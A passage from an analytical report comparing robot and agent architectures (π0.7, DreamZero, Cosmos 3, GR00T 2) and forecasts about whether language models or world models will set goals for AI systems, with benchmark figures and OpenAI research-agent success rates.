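4. The world model draws new pictures when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first.

A world model now supplies subgoal images, though the robot can run without them. Ai and colleagues call the world model lightweight, but they built it from an image model with 14 billion parameters, almost three times as many as the five billion in the robot's vision-language-action model.

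In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, a person had to supply the goal image. In π0.7, a language model describes the desired result and a world model generates an image of it. The world model determines some visual details, such as where the gripper should hold a fridge handle, but it doesn't decide to open the fridge, nor does it compare possible plans as LeCun's planner would.

It is less clear which part of the system determines success. The high-level policy in effect marks a subtask as finished by moving to the next one. Human annotators scored recorded attempts from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and when the robot runs, the developers always request a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The control loop that Ai and colleagues published has no step for ending or refusing a job, so an operator or other software has to do that.

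| Decision | Gemini Robotics with ER 2 | Helix 02 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the request means | ER 2 | System 2 | High-level policy or human coach |
| Which subgoals | ER 2, in words | System 2, in numbers | High-level policy or coach, with visual detail from the world model |
| What counts as success | ER 2 | System 2, implicitly | High-level policy or coach, by moving to the next subtask |
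| When to stop or refuse | ER 2, with human help | System 2, so far as it controls the sequence | Operator or other software |

### Tests with and without the upper level

The LIBERO-PRO experiment in the first section is still the cleanest evidence that an upper level helps, because it kept π0.5 fixed, but it was run in simulation. Ai and colleagues provide evidence from real robots on tasks absent from π0.7's robot training data, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer.

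The air-fryer task has several stages and can take five minutes. The researchers say that asking π0.7 to do the whole task would not work. When a person coached it one step at a time ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"), it did much better. The team then trained the high-level policy on the coach's instructions. Across five new tasks, the robot performed about as well with this policy as with the human coach, and the team didn't need to record any new arm movements.

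The coaching experiment shows that a trained language policy can replace the coach. It is weaker evidence that the policy can break down an unfamiliar task on its own, because a person had already worked out the steps for each task. Older models did very poorly with the same kind of coaching because they couldn't follow the instructions, so a good upper level is of little use unless the lower level can follow its instructions.

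The upper level seems to matter less on familiar jobs. π0.7 can replace a trash bag when told only to take out the trash, and the LIBERO-PRO results support the same conclusion. The case for putting a language model at the top is therefore stronger for the open-ended requests that forecasters care about than for a robot that repeats a few chores.

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 with and without the world model. The world model's pictures made little difference for short new tasks, such as wiping headphones with a cloth. They helped with unusual requests, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". They were critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because its training data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave.

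π0.7 is therefore hard to classify with the switch-off check in the first section, because without its world model the robot can still do most tasks but struggles with at least one. People who expect robots to use world models while they work, and not only in training, can fairly count π0.7 as evidence for their view. Removing the language policy would be a bigger change, because someone would then have to tell the world model what to draw.

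### Spatial detail that words leave out

Critics object that a sentence is a poor way to control a robot's hand, and Ai and colleagues largely agree. They point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, and that it is hard to describe exactly what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like. They add a picture to the sentence, while Figure replaces the sentence with latent vectors. Both keep the language model but pass more information to the action model than a sentence can.

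The team had no recordings of its UR5e robot folding laundry, and the robot's arms are longer and heavier than those of the robots that had learned to fold. The generated images improved its shirt folding, apparently by showing grasps that suited the new arms. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but had never folded a shirt with this one.

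*PLaW-VLA* (2026) combines a vision-language model with a world model of the kind LeCun advocates. The vision-language model interprets the instruction, and the world model predicts the numbers that the V-JEPA 2 encoder would produce for future frames, rather than the frames themselves. The action model uses both outputs. On the longest simulated tasks in randomised scenes, this system succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for π0.5. On LIBERO, an easier benchmark where π0.5 already scored 96.9%, the gain was only half a point.

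A JEPA can therefore improve a robot without directing it. Here it predicts what will happen next, while a language model still interprets the request. A language model would also still interpret the request if video-based policies replaced VLAs, which Nvidia's Jim Fan has called obsolete.

### Errors that pass between levels

Adding a level also adds a place where things can go wrong. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the VLA completes each one 90% of the time. Without any checking, it finishes the whole task only 35% of the time (0.9^10). An upper model that notices failures can order a retry. If it detects a fraction $d$ of them and allows one retry per step, the chance of finishing all ten steps is

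$$\left(p + (1-p)\,d\,p\right)^{10}$$

where $p$ is the chance that one attempt works. With $p = 0.9$, a model that detects 90% of failures raises the total to 83%, and one that detects only half raises it to 57%. The calculation assumes that a retry is possible, which isn't true of a broken glass, and that the upper model never mistakes a success for a failure.

Google DeepMind answers this objection with progress tracking, and the arithmetic shows why that could be worth the extra model. But the upper model can also choose the wrong step, and a VLA that follows instructions more closely makes that worse. In one test, Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put dishes in the trash and trash in the bin for dishes, the reverse of its training. Earlier models tended to do what they had been trained to do, while π0.7 was much better at following the instruction. This is an improvement when the instruction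 is intended, but if the language model above π0.7 mistakenly tells it to throw away the dishes, its training is less likely to prevent the error.

A world model between the levels can pass its own errors to the action model. Physical Intelligence tries to prepare the VLA for flawed pictures by including many generated ones in training, and it gives subgoal pictures to only a quarter of the training examples. *PLaW-VLA* similarly trains its policy to work without predictions some of the time. Even so, when testers moved the camera in a benchmark called LIBERO-Plus, the system succeeded only 41.5% of the time, against 56.4% for a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT. *PLaW-VLA* explains that camera changes and image noise disrupt the observations from which the system predicts the future. The system succeeded 93.6% of the time when the background changed, so its world model handles a new background much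 better than LeWorldModel did in the recolouring tests.

### The cost of demonstrations

A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but a VLA also needs recordings of robots at work. Hong and Ren point out that these recordings are hard to collect across many tasks, places and robot bodies, which limits how far developers can scale up VLAs. V-JEPA 2 trained mostly on video, which is far more plentiful and needs no record of motor commands.

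Physical Intelligence tries to waste less data by training π0.7 on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good demonstrations, with labels that tell them apart. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by speed and quality, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but more data could make the model worse when the labels were left out. Removing the most diverse fifth of the robot data also hurt performance much more than removing a random fifth.

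Coaching takes even less work, because a person only has to talk. Google DeepMind instead makes its models easier to move between robots. Parada reports that a smaller VLA, which runs on the robot, can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Gasgoo reports that the company also uses Gemini 4 Argon to generate simulated training data.

Robot data is still more expensive to collect than video, and π0.7 itself is trained partly on videos of people. The objection is therefore serious for VLAs and may well lead developers towards video-based policies. It applies much less to the upper level, where a language model can draw on general knowledge and, in the coaching experiment, learned new tasks from spoken steps alone.

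### What the developers predict

None of the three developers has made a forecast as specific as LeCun's. Physical Intelligence wants to create "a model that will control any robot to do any task" and predicts that general-purpose models will lead to a "Cambrian explosion" of robot applications. That forecast is about how widely people will use such models and could come true whichever component sets the goals. Parada calls Gemini Robotics 2 a milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence in the physical world and wants robots that work alongside people, but makes no prediction about architecture. Hassabis expects Gemini and world models to merge, which is the nearest thing to a company forecast about architecture.

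Figure's three-level system and the other two systems all have a language model at the top. These design choices are weaker evidence than forecasts about 2030, because a company may use a language model today as the best component available and replace it when something better comes along. Still, three competing companies that differ over almost everything below the top level made the same choice there.

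Few of these systems would yet qualify for the first section's robot count, which covers models on sale. Developers can use ER 2 through Google AI Studio, but Google DeepMind offers its VLAs only to selected partners. Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its paid interface to outside developers in October 2026, with a waitlist. Figure keeps Helix for its own robots.

The change most likely to weaken the language model's role may be one to Physical Intelligence's own design. In π0.7, the world model generates images of the scene only a few seconds ahead, and only after it receives a written subtask. If a later version could go straight from "clear the table" to a series of images ending with a clear table, the world model would choose the subgoals and define success. Judges of the forecast would then have to decide whether the world model still counted as a language model, since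 the network Physical Intelligence started from can already both interpret and generate images.

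## Nvidia's prediction that world models will replace language backbones in robots

Physical Intelligence added a world model to a robot policy that starts from a vision-language model. Nvidia wants to replace the vision-language model. Jim Fan, who leads the company's robotics research, predicts that robot policies will be built on video models instead, and he considers the vision-language-action model (VLA) outdated. As the first section noted, a new backbone can control the robot's movements without changing which component sets its goals.

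### What Fan said in April 2026

Fan made the forecast in a 20-minute talk called "Robotics' End Game" at a conference that the venture capital firm Sequoia held in San Francisco on 20 April, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). According to Sugi's *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (2026), Fan asked for a moment of silence for VLAs and then said, "Rest in peace. Long live world action models." The blunter slogan "VLAs are dead" comes from Sugi's title, and Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* also treats it as someone's later summary of the idea. The summary is fair, because "rest in peace" implies that Fan expects VLAs to fall out of use.

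Most of a VLA's parameters serve language, and Fan argues that this makes the model good at "knowledge and nouns" but weaker at "physics and verbs". An early VLA could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, which took knowledge of celebrities but only an ordinary movement. Fan expects robotics to repeat the history of language models, except that developers would first train a model to predict the next state of the physical world instead of the next word. They would then fine-tune it on robot actions and finally improve it by trial and error.

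Fan described the replacement of VLAs as already under way but gave no date for it in the talk. Fan expects teleoperation, in which people steer robots to record training data, to shrink to a negligible share within a year or two. In two to three years, Fan expects observers to be unable to tell whether a person or a robot did a wide range of physical jobs. Fan is 95% certain that robotics will reach the end of its "technology tree" by 2040, the point at which robots would design and build their own successors.

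Only that last milestone raises the question of who sets the goals, because a robot that designs its successor has to decide what to improve. Fan didn't say which component would decide. In an earlier milestone, the "physical API", factories would take a design file as input and return a finished product, so the goal would instead come from whoever sent the file.

### How DreamZero turns video into movement

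Fan's main example was DreamZero, a world action model (WAM) that Ye, Ge and colleagues presented in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). They built it from Wan 2.1, an open 14-billion-parameter video generator that animates a still image according to a text description. DreamZero takes in recent camera frames, an instruction and the robot's current joint positions. It outputs the next 1.6 seconds of video and, on a two-armed robot, the 48 commands that go with it.

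Ye and colleagues split this prediction into two factors:

$$p(o', a \mid o, c, q) = p(o' \mid o, c, q)\; p(a \mid o, o', q)$$

where $o$ stands for the frames so far, $c$ for the instruction, $q$ for the robot's position, $o'$ for the future frames and $a$ for the commands. The first factor is video prediction. Given a view of the dinner table and the words "put the glass on the tray", what will the cameras show next? The second is inverse dynamics, which means working out the commands that lead from one view to another.

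The instruction $c$ appears only in the first factor. In this factorization, the text determines the video, which determines the movement. DreamZero uses a single network for both factors, so the text can also influence the commands directly, but in practice the arm follows the video closely. Most failures began with a bad video, which the robot then followed.

LeCun's planner compares many predicted futures, whereas DreamZero predicts one and acts on it. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) also distinguishes the two approaches, classing a WAM as a policy that may use a world model for planning but doesn't have to. If Fan's prediction came true, it would therefore not prove LeCun right, and LeCun doesn't count video generators as world models anyway.

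Video models are slow, so much of the paper is about making DreamZero faster. DreamZero starts from random noise and refines the video and the commands over several rounds. A simple version took 5.7 seconds to generate each burst of movement, longer than the burst itself lasted. Ye and colleagues split the work between two chips, reused intermediate results, lowered the numerical precision and trained a variant, DreamZero-Flash, to choose good commands while the video is still blurry. These changes cut the time to 150 milliseconds, or about seven updates a second. The robot keeps moving while the model prepares the next burst. Real camera frames then replace the generated ones in the model's memory, so errors don't accumulate as they do in Genie 3.

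DreamZero performs worse when it runs faster. On a table-clearing task, it made 83% progress with four rounds of refinement, which took 350 milliseconds. With one round, the Flash version made 74% progress and the ordinary version made 52%.

### DreamZero against VLAs

For the main comparison, people steered AgiBot G1 robots, which have two arms and wheels, through about 500 hours of varied work in 22 homes, shops, offices and other places. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6, on these recordings. They tested the models somewhere else, with objects that weren't in the recordings. Each model made 80 attempts at a set of ten tasks from the recordings, such as folding shirts and stacking bowls, and another 80 at a set of ten tasks that weren't in them, such as ironing and untying shoelaces.

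The scores measure task progress, so unfinished tasks can earn partial credit. DreamZero averaged more than twice the best VLA's score, with 62.2% against 27.4% on familiar tasks and 39.5% against 16.3% on new ones, even though both VLAs had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. Without that training, the VLAs scored close to zero. DreamZero's average on new tasks includes 85.7% for taking a hat off a mannequin, so it did poorly on many of the others.

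DreamZero is larger than the VLAs, so Ye and colleagues tested whether size explained the difference by building VLAs of 5 and 14 billion parameters and training them on the same varied data. Both scored 0% on easy pick-and-place tasks, while DreamZero scored 21% at 5 billion parameters and 50% at 14 billion. The VLAs often hovered near an object without touching it. This comparison is the clearest evidence for Fan's view that the backbone matters. But VLAs work well in other laboratories, so scores of zero on easy tasks also suggest that the training didn't suit them.

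DreamZero's lead over VLAs shrinks when the models are trained on many hours of recordings of one job. With 12 to 40 hours of recordings for each of three jobs, DreamZero was well ahead of the best VLA at packing fruit but about level with it at folding shirts and clearing tables. Companies that want a robot for a single task may therefore gain little from the new backbone.

DreamZero's ability to learn from other bodies is harder to judge. After it trained on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, with no record of motor commands, its progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from a different robot raised it to 55.4%. Both are relative gains of more than 40%, but the standard errors are 7.6 to 10.4 points, so either gain could be partly luck. In another test, 30 minutes of recordings (55 attempts at 11 tasks) were enough to adapt DreamZero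 to a new two-armed robot. It then followed instructions about objects that weren't in those recordings, including pumpkins and teddy bears. All of these tests were variants of picking things up and putting them down, and the new robot had grippers much like the old one's.

### Results from other tests

RoboArena is the nearest thing to an independent replication. Anyone with the right Franka arm can give two policies the same real-world task, without knowing which is which, and record which does better. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* reports April 2026 scores of 1750 for DreamZero and 1622 for π0.5. If the scores work like chess ratings, DreamZero would win about 68% of head-to-head comparisons. DreamZero was trained on one public robot dataset, DROID.

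The same scores give some reason to doubt Fan's prediction. π0, an older VLA from the same company as π0.5, scored 1475, which was 147 points below π0.5. That gap is larger than the 128 points between π0.5 and DreamZero, so better training of VLAs had recently raised scores as much as a change of backbone. The comparison also leaves out π0.7, which came out in the month of the talk.

| Test | Measure | DreamZero | Best VLA tested |
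|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks in new places | Progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | Progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | Progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | Full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| RoboArena, April 2026 | Rating | 1750 | 1622 |
| RoboLab, simulated tasks | Full success | 25.7% | 28.0% |

The success rates on the Franka arm come from 40 attempts each, so they amount to nine successes against five. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, π0.5 finished slightly ahead of DreamZero. That result comes from Nvidia's own technical report on Cosmos 3, so a rival's bias can't explain it. A model trained on real video may do less well in simulated scenes, and RoboLab gives no credit for a good attempt that fails at the end. Still, a nearly twofold advantage that disappears on another benchmark isn't enough to show that VLAs will be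 replaced.

Researchers have only begun to compare the two families under matched conditions. Nvidia's post describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that tested two WAMs and π0.5 under the same disturbances in simulation. The WAMs were robust without needing as broad a mixture of training data. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that the two families also differ in ways that success rates don't capture, though its evidence is also limited to simulation and can't establish causes.

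*Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* is much more cautious than Fan. It finds "no real winner" so far and predicts that WAMs will become the second major recipe alongside VLAs, with hybrids the most likely outcome. Nvidia's site therefore carries two forecasts, and the cautious one fits the published comparisons better.

### What it costs to predict video

DreamZero needs two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre chips to reach seven updates a second, while VLAs can run at more than 20 on a consumer graphics card. In tests that Nvidia cites, WAMs that generated video took 590 to 800 milliseconds per burst of movement, against about 190 for π0.5. A training example for a WAM contains roughly ten times as many tokens as one for a VLA. Nvidia sells the chips that would do this extra computation, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast, as LeCun and Hassabis do in theirs.

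One way to reduce the computation is to stop generating video while the robot is running. Fast-WAM learns by predicting video but skips that step in operation, and on simulated benchmarks it roughly matched a similar model that keeps it. By the switch-off check from the first section, Fast-WAM uses video prediction only for training. If the result holds on real robots, a video backbone helps because of what the network learned in training, and a robot wouldn't need to predict video while it works. That would be consistent with Fan's forecast about backbones, but it would weaken the case that robots will come to make decisions through explicit prediction.

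### Cosmos 3 and its two halves

*Cosmos 3*, Nvidia's technical report on a larger family of models, uses almost the same example as the first section, a home robot told to clean a dining table after dinner. At present, *Cosmos 3* (2026) explains, such a robot needs a vision-language model to find the dishes and write a plan, a VLA or WAM to move, and a world model to evaluate possible futures. Cosmos 3 combines these abilities in a single network with two halves:

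- **The reasoner** reads text, images and video and writes text one token at a time, as a chatbot does.
- **The generator** starts from noise and refines it into images, video, sound or robot actions.

The halves exchange information through attention, the operation by which each token collects information from other tokens. Leaving out a detail about word order, the report gives it as

$$O_R = \mathrm{Attn}(Q_R, K_R, V_R)$$
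$$O_G = \mathrm{Attn}(Q_G, [K_R; K_G], [V_R; V_G])$$

where $R$ marks the reasoner and $G$ the generator. $Q$ describes what a token is looking for, and $K$ and $V$ describe what the available tokens have to offer. The generator draws on both halves, but the reasoner draws only on itself. Information therefore flows one way, from the reasoner to the generator.

Within a single pass, influence runs only from the reasoner, the language half of the model, to the generator's prediction. If the reasoner has processed "clear the table" and the generator's video shows the wine glass falling, the reasoner does not receive that video during the pass. A developer could feed the finished clip back to the reasoner, which accepts video as input, and ask for a new plan, but that would be an extra loop around the model.

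Nvidia describes a WAM as a policy in which a video world model replaces the language backbone. Cosmos 3 fits that description badly. In the two sizes that Nvidia released with the report, both halves of the model started as copies of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The 16-billion-parameter version, Nano, consists of two copies of an 8-billion-parameter original, and Nvidia retrained one of them to generate images, video and other outputs. That generator learned from hundreds of millions of videos, but it began as a language backbone and works alongside another one. DreamZero is closer to what Fan described, but it still processes its instructions with a text encoder that it inherited from Wan and that Ye and colleagues left unchanged.

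Nvidia has since moved on to Cosmos 3.5, which Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, announced in October.

### The rise from 28.1% to 36.8%

Nvidia turned Cosmos 3 Nano into a robot policy by training it further on DROID, then tested it on RoboLab. Each RoboLab task has a vague, a default and a specific version of its instruction.

| Policy | Vague | Default | Specific |
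|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano, with earlier action training | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, without it | 16.7% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| DreamZero (WAM) | 14.9% | 25.7% | 23.9% |

The policies in the first two rows have the same architecture and number of parameters, and Nvidia gave them the same final training on DROID. Before that, the better policy had been through an additional training stage of 2.4 trillion tokens, about a quarter of it data about actions by robots, vehicles, cameras and human hands. *Beyond VLAs* is therefore mistaken in calling the rise from 28.1% to 36.8% "clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture".

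The comparison shows that the additional stage helped, but not how much of the gain came from the action data, because the stage also included much more image and video training. The advantage may also shrink with enough fine-tuning. On LIBERO-10, another simulated benchmark, the version with the additional stage succeeded 24.6% of the time after 500 rounds of fine-tuning, while the other version failed every time. After 2,000 rounds, they succeeded 97.4% and 95.2% of the time, respectively.

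The second and third rows give a better comparison of the architectures. On default instructions, Cosmos 3 without earlier action training scored about the same as π0.5, the VLA that Fan had just declared obsolete. Supporters of WAMs can fairly reply that π0.5 had already learned from many other robots, so matching it with less robot data is an achievement. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training a VLA and a WAM on the same action data from the start.

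Cosmos 3 also topped the RoboArena table on 30 May 2026 with a rating of 1870. The rating came from only 20 comparisons, and its standard deviation of 122 points was larger than its 85-point lead over the next policy. DreamZero, also a WAM, was rated 1732 from 211 comparisons, above π0.5's 1555 from 799, so the evidence that WAMs do well in real rooms doesn't depend on Cosmos 3.

The results for vague instructions matter most for goal-setting. The best policy succeeded about half as often with a vague instruction as with a specific one. On the hardest tasks, its success rate fell from 29.4% to 4.1%, and π0.5's fell from 14.7% to 5.3%. Changing the backbone improved the execution of clear instructions, but both kinds of policy still depended on someone to make the instructions clear.

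### Who writes the instruction

In the DreamZero experiments, Ye and colleagues typed the prompts for the main tests and for more than 100 additional tasks, such as popping a balloon or pressing a lift button. In *on the current state of world models for physical intelligence*, vishruthb (2026) quotes Fan calling the system a first step towards "open-vocab prompting", in which a user still gives the instructions but can ask for anything in ordinary words.

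DreamZero can't break a long job into steps by itself, mainly because its memory is too short. The AgiBot recordings last 4.4 minutes on average and contain about 42 subtasks, or one about every six seconds. DreamZero's visual memory lasts a little over six seconds, so it covers only about one subtask. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call DreamZero a "System 1" model, meaning a fast, reactive one. For long tasks, they propose either adding a "System 2" planner above it or building a WAM with a much longer memory.

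Cosmos 3 relies on a language model more openly. For general video generation, a language model first expands the user's short request into a detailed description of the scene's layout, events and sounds. The language model therefore determines what should happen, and in what order, before the generator produces a frame. Nvidia used either the Cosmos 3 reasoner or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for this step. The robot policy instead got the shorter instructions that came with the DROID data.

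On 9 November 2026, Nvidia turned GR00T, previously one of the best-known vision-language-action models (VLAs), into a world action model (WAM). The new version, GR00T 2, takes the System 2 route. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that a reasoning model above GR00T 2 plans the task and checks the work. With both models running, the robot attempted to assemble three kinds of toy 100 times each and succeeded 97 or 98 times with each kind.

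GR00T 2 is the best evidence so far for Fan's forecast about backbones, since Nvidia replaced its own VLA. Average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video in training grew. On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% with five. Fan's prediction about teleoperation is also on course. The training data included 403,000 hours of first-person human video and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, about 5% of the total.

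Nvidia changed the part that moves the arm and kept a reasoning model above it to decide what the arm should do. That upper layer looks much like the one in Google DeepMind's and Figure's robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, gives a reason to expect this division of labour to last. A WAM's video model has learned how scenes change, but not how to follow or reason about language.

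### Has a world model chosen a subgoal?

At a very small scale, DreamZero constantly works out intermediate steps toward a goal. When it predicts a hand moving around a jug to reach a glass, the position beside the jug is one such step. But each prediction covers only 1.6 seconds. The table-clearing test comes closer to longer-range planning, since the robot had to sort five pieces of rubbish and five dishes into two bins. When it got one instruction for the whole table, it chose the order of the items. But it had learned from 40 hours of recordings of people doing the same job, so choosing the order needed little planning.

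Larger video models can follow a sequence of steps. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* tested Google's Veo 3.1 by giving it a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asking for a video in which the arm pushed down the lever and then picked up an orange. The video showed the steps in the right order, though the lever never went fully down and the gripper turned into a hand with four fingers. But the prompt had spelled out both steps, so Veo only had to illustrate a plan that a person had made.

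The strongest candidate is Cortex 2.0, from the robotics company Sereact. According to Nvidia, its world model generates several possible futures, scores them for progress, risk and efficiency, and passes the best one to the policy. This is close to LeCun's planner, and picking the best future in effect picks a subgoal. But the scoring criteria still come from outside the prediction, and progress can't be scored until someone has specified the task. Cortex 2.0 could therefore take over choosing subgoals, one of the four decisions, without changing what interprets the request.

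Vincent Sitzmann, who builds video world models at MIT, has no stake in Nvidia's forecast and agrees with half of it. In *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026), he calls language "the wrong language for embodied intelligence". But when asked about using video models for "deciding what to do", he describes that as an open research question. A researcher still chooses the task for his group's Large Video Planner. If the researcher asks it to show someone picking up a mug, the model generates the video, and a robot can copy the hand's path.

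*World Action Agent* (2026) instead keeps a vision-language model in charge of manipulation decisions and lets it rehearse actions with a world model first. This avoids fine-tuning the vision-language model to output actions, which may weaken its general understanding. Fan also wants to avoid this problem with VLAs, but by replacing the language backbone with a world model.

Ye and colleagues' second proposal, a WAM with a longer memory, is the route to goal-setting that would depend least on a language model. If someone told such a robot once to "clear the table", and it cleared plates and glasses for ten minutes with no other model directing it, the WAM would be choosing the subgoals and recognising when it had finished. No published test of DreamZero, Cosmos 3 or GR00T 2 comes close to this. Such a robot would go in the separate column of the first section's count, with VLAs that work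 alone.

### Competition from general-purpose models

By November 2026 Fan was joking about a different rival: general-purpose reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had begun to control robots directly. Before presenting GR00T 2 at a robotics conference in Austin, he told the audience that "winter is coming", 易 reports. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab's 120 tasks, about twice the 36.8% that had put Cosmos 3 in first place a few months earlier. But it took 18.56 seconds for each inference, too slow to catch a slipping glass, while the fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about 124 milliseconds. Specialised action models are therefore still useful for tasks that need quick reactions.

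Fan ended the talk by announcing that summer had arrived with GR00T 2. Nvidia is backing both world models and language models for robots. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presents the company's world action models alongside "agentic robotics", in which frontier AI agents write readable code for robots. Fan's April forecast didn't account for the possibility that video-based policies could replace VLAs while language models gain more control over robots than they had before.

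## General-purpose language models as agents

The companies behind the leading language models mostly forecast what AI will be able to do and by when. They seldom say which component will be in control, so their forecasts are hard to compare with LeCun's. For example, if AI ran a whole research department in 2028 under the direction of a world-model planner, OpenAI would have met its target even though a language model was not directing the work.

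### Who predicts an architecture

According to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic head Dario Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would take over everything software developers do within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Neither prediction specified an architecture. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected powerful AI to resemble the LLMs of the time in form, but allowed that it might have a different architecture.

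OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028, according to its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, but it has not stated what architecture the system will use. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the target to October 2025, when Sam Altman also promised an intern-level assistant by September 2026. OpenAI says it met that first deadline with coding agents built on its language models. OpenAI assumes in its plan that the same kind of system will meet the 2028 target.

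Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes closest to predicting the architecture itself. In a 2023 talk he described the language model as "the kernel process of an emerging operating system". The kernel is the core program of an operating system, which allocates memory and controls what runs next. In Karpathy's analogy, the text the model can currently see is the working memory, files and the internet are the disk, and calculators, browsers and other models are programs that the language model calls. A world model would presumably be another such program. Karpathy gave no date for this, but in an October 2025 interview he said agents would take about a decade to work as well as a human employee or intern, partly because they couldn't learn continually.

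The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

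The change rests mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 ($2^{0.8}$). METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. For that range, the same calculation gives factors from 1.2 to 2.4, a wide range on which to base a forecast for next year.

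This forecast assumes, rather than predicts, that language models will keep directing agents. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI can finish, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three trends come from LLM agents, and a 2027 date leaves almost no time to switch to another architecture before then.

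After 2027, a company with thousands of automated researchers could test LeCun's architecture, or one not yet invented, much faster than AMI Labs can. LeCun's forecast depends on the industry switching very quickly once planners work, and automated research is one of the few things that could cause this. So the forecast that seems most favorable to language models in the short run also implies that their position will be less predictable by 2030.

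A deliberate slowdown in AI development would keep language models directing AI agents for longer. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### What the sceptical researchers were asked

People who doubt that language models will keep directing AI agents often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025 in a panel report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI).

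The 76% is a clear majority, but on a question that only partly overlaps with this one. Someone who shares Demis Hassabis's view, that large pretrained models will be part of AGI but may not be enough, would also answer "unlikely", so the 76% includes people who expect language models to remain central. The respondents were self-selected and were judging the approaches of early 2025 or before. Developers have since changed their methods a good deal, mostly by adding reinforcement learning on long tasks.

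It would be easy to survey people on which component will interpret requests, choose subgoals, judge success and decide when to stop in most agents in 2030. Robotics researchers have discussed a similar question. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that most people at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, expected general-purpose models and specialised robot models to keep separate roles. This is a journalist's impression of the conference rather than the result of a poll.

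### Research work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of agents doing difficult work inside a company. It defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour, though this doesn't mean that they did three times as much useful work.

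In November OpenAI updated its figures in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

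Success also varied greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Given that 25% rate, agents look very unlikely to replace all software developers by Amodei's first deadline, which is weeks away.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise may not be due to better agents alone. This could bias the figures in either direction, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work, while those who have learned what agents do badly will stop asking for it. The grading is also a weakness, since OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task in the September figures had succeeded and left out uncertain outcomes.

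The table does bear on one of LeCun's best-known arguments against LLMs, which is that their errors compound. If each step has a chance $e$ of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$P(n) = (1-e)^n$$

so a task twice as long has the square of the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks should then manage about 21% of four-to-eight-hour ones, and the October figure was 35%. In March the formula would have given 5%, and the figure was 13%. Success falls with length much more slowly than the argument implies.

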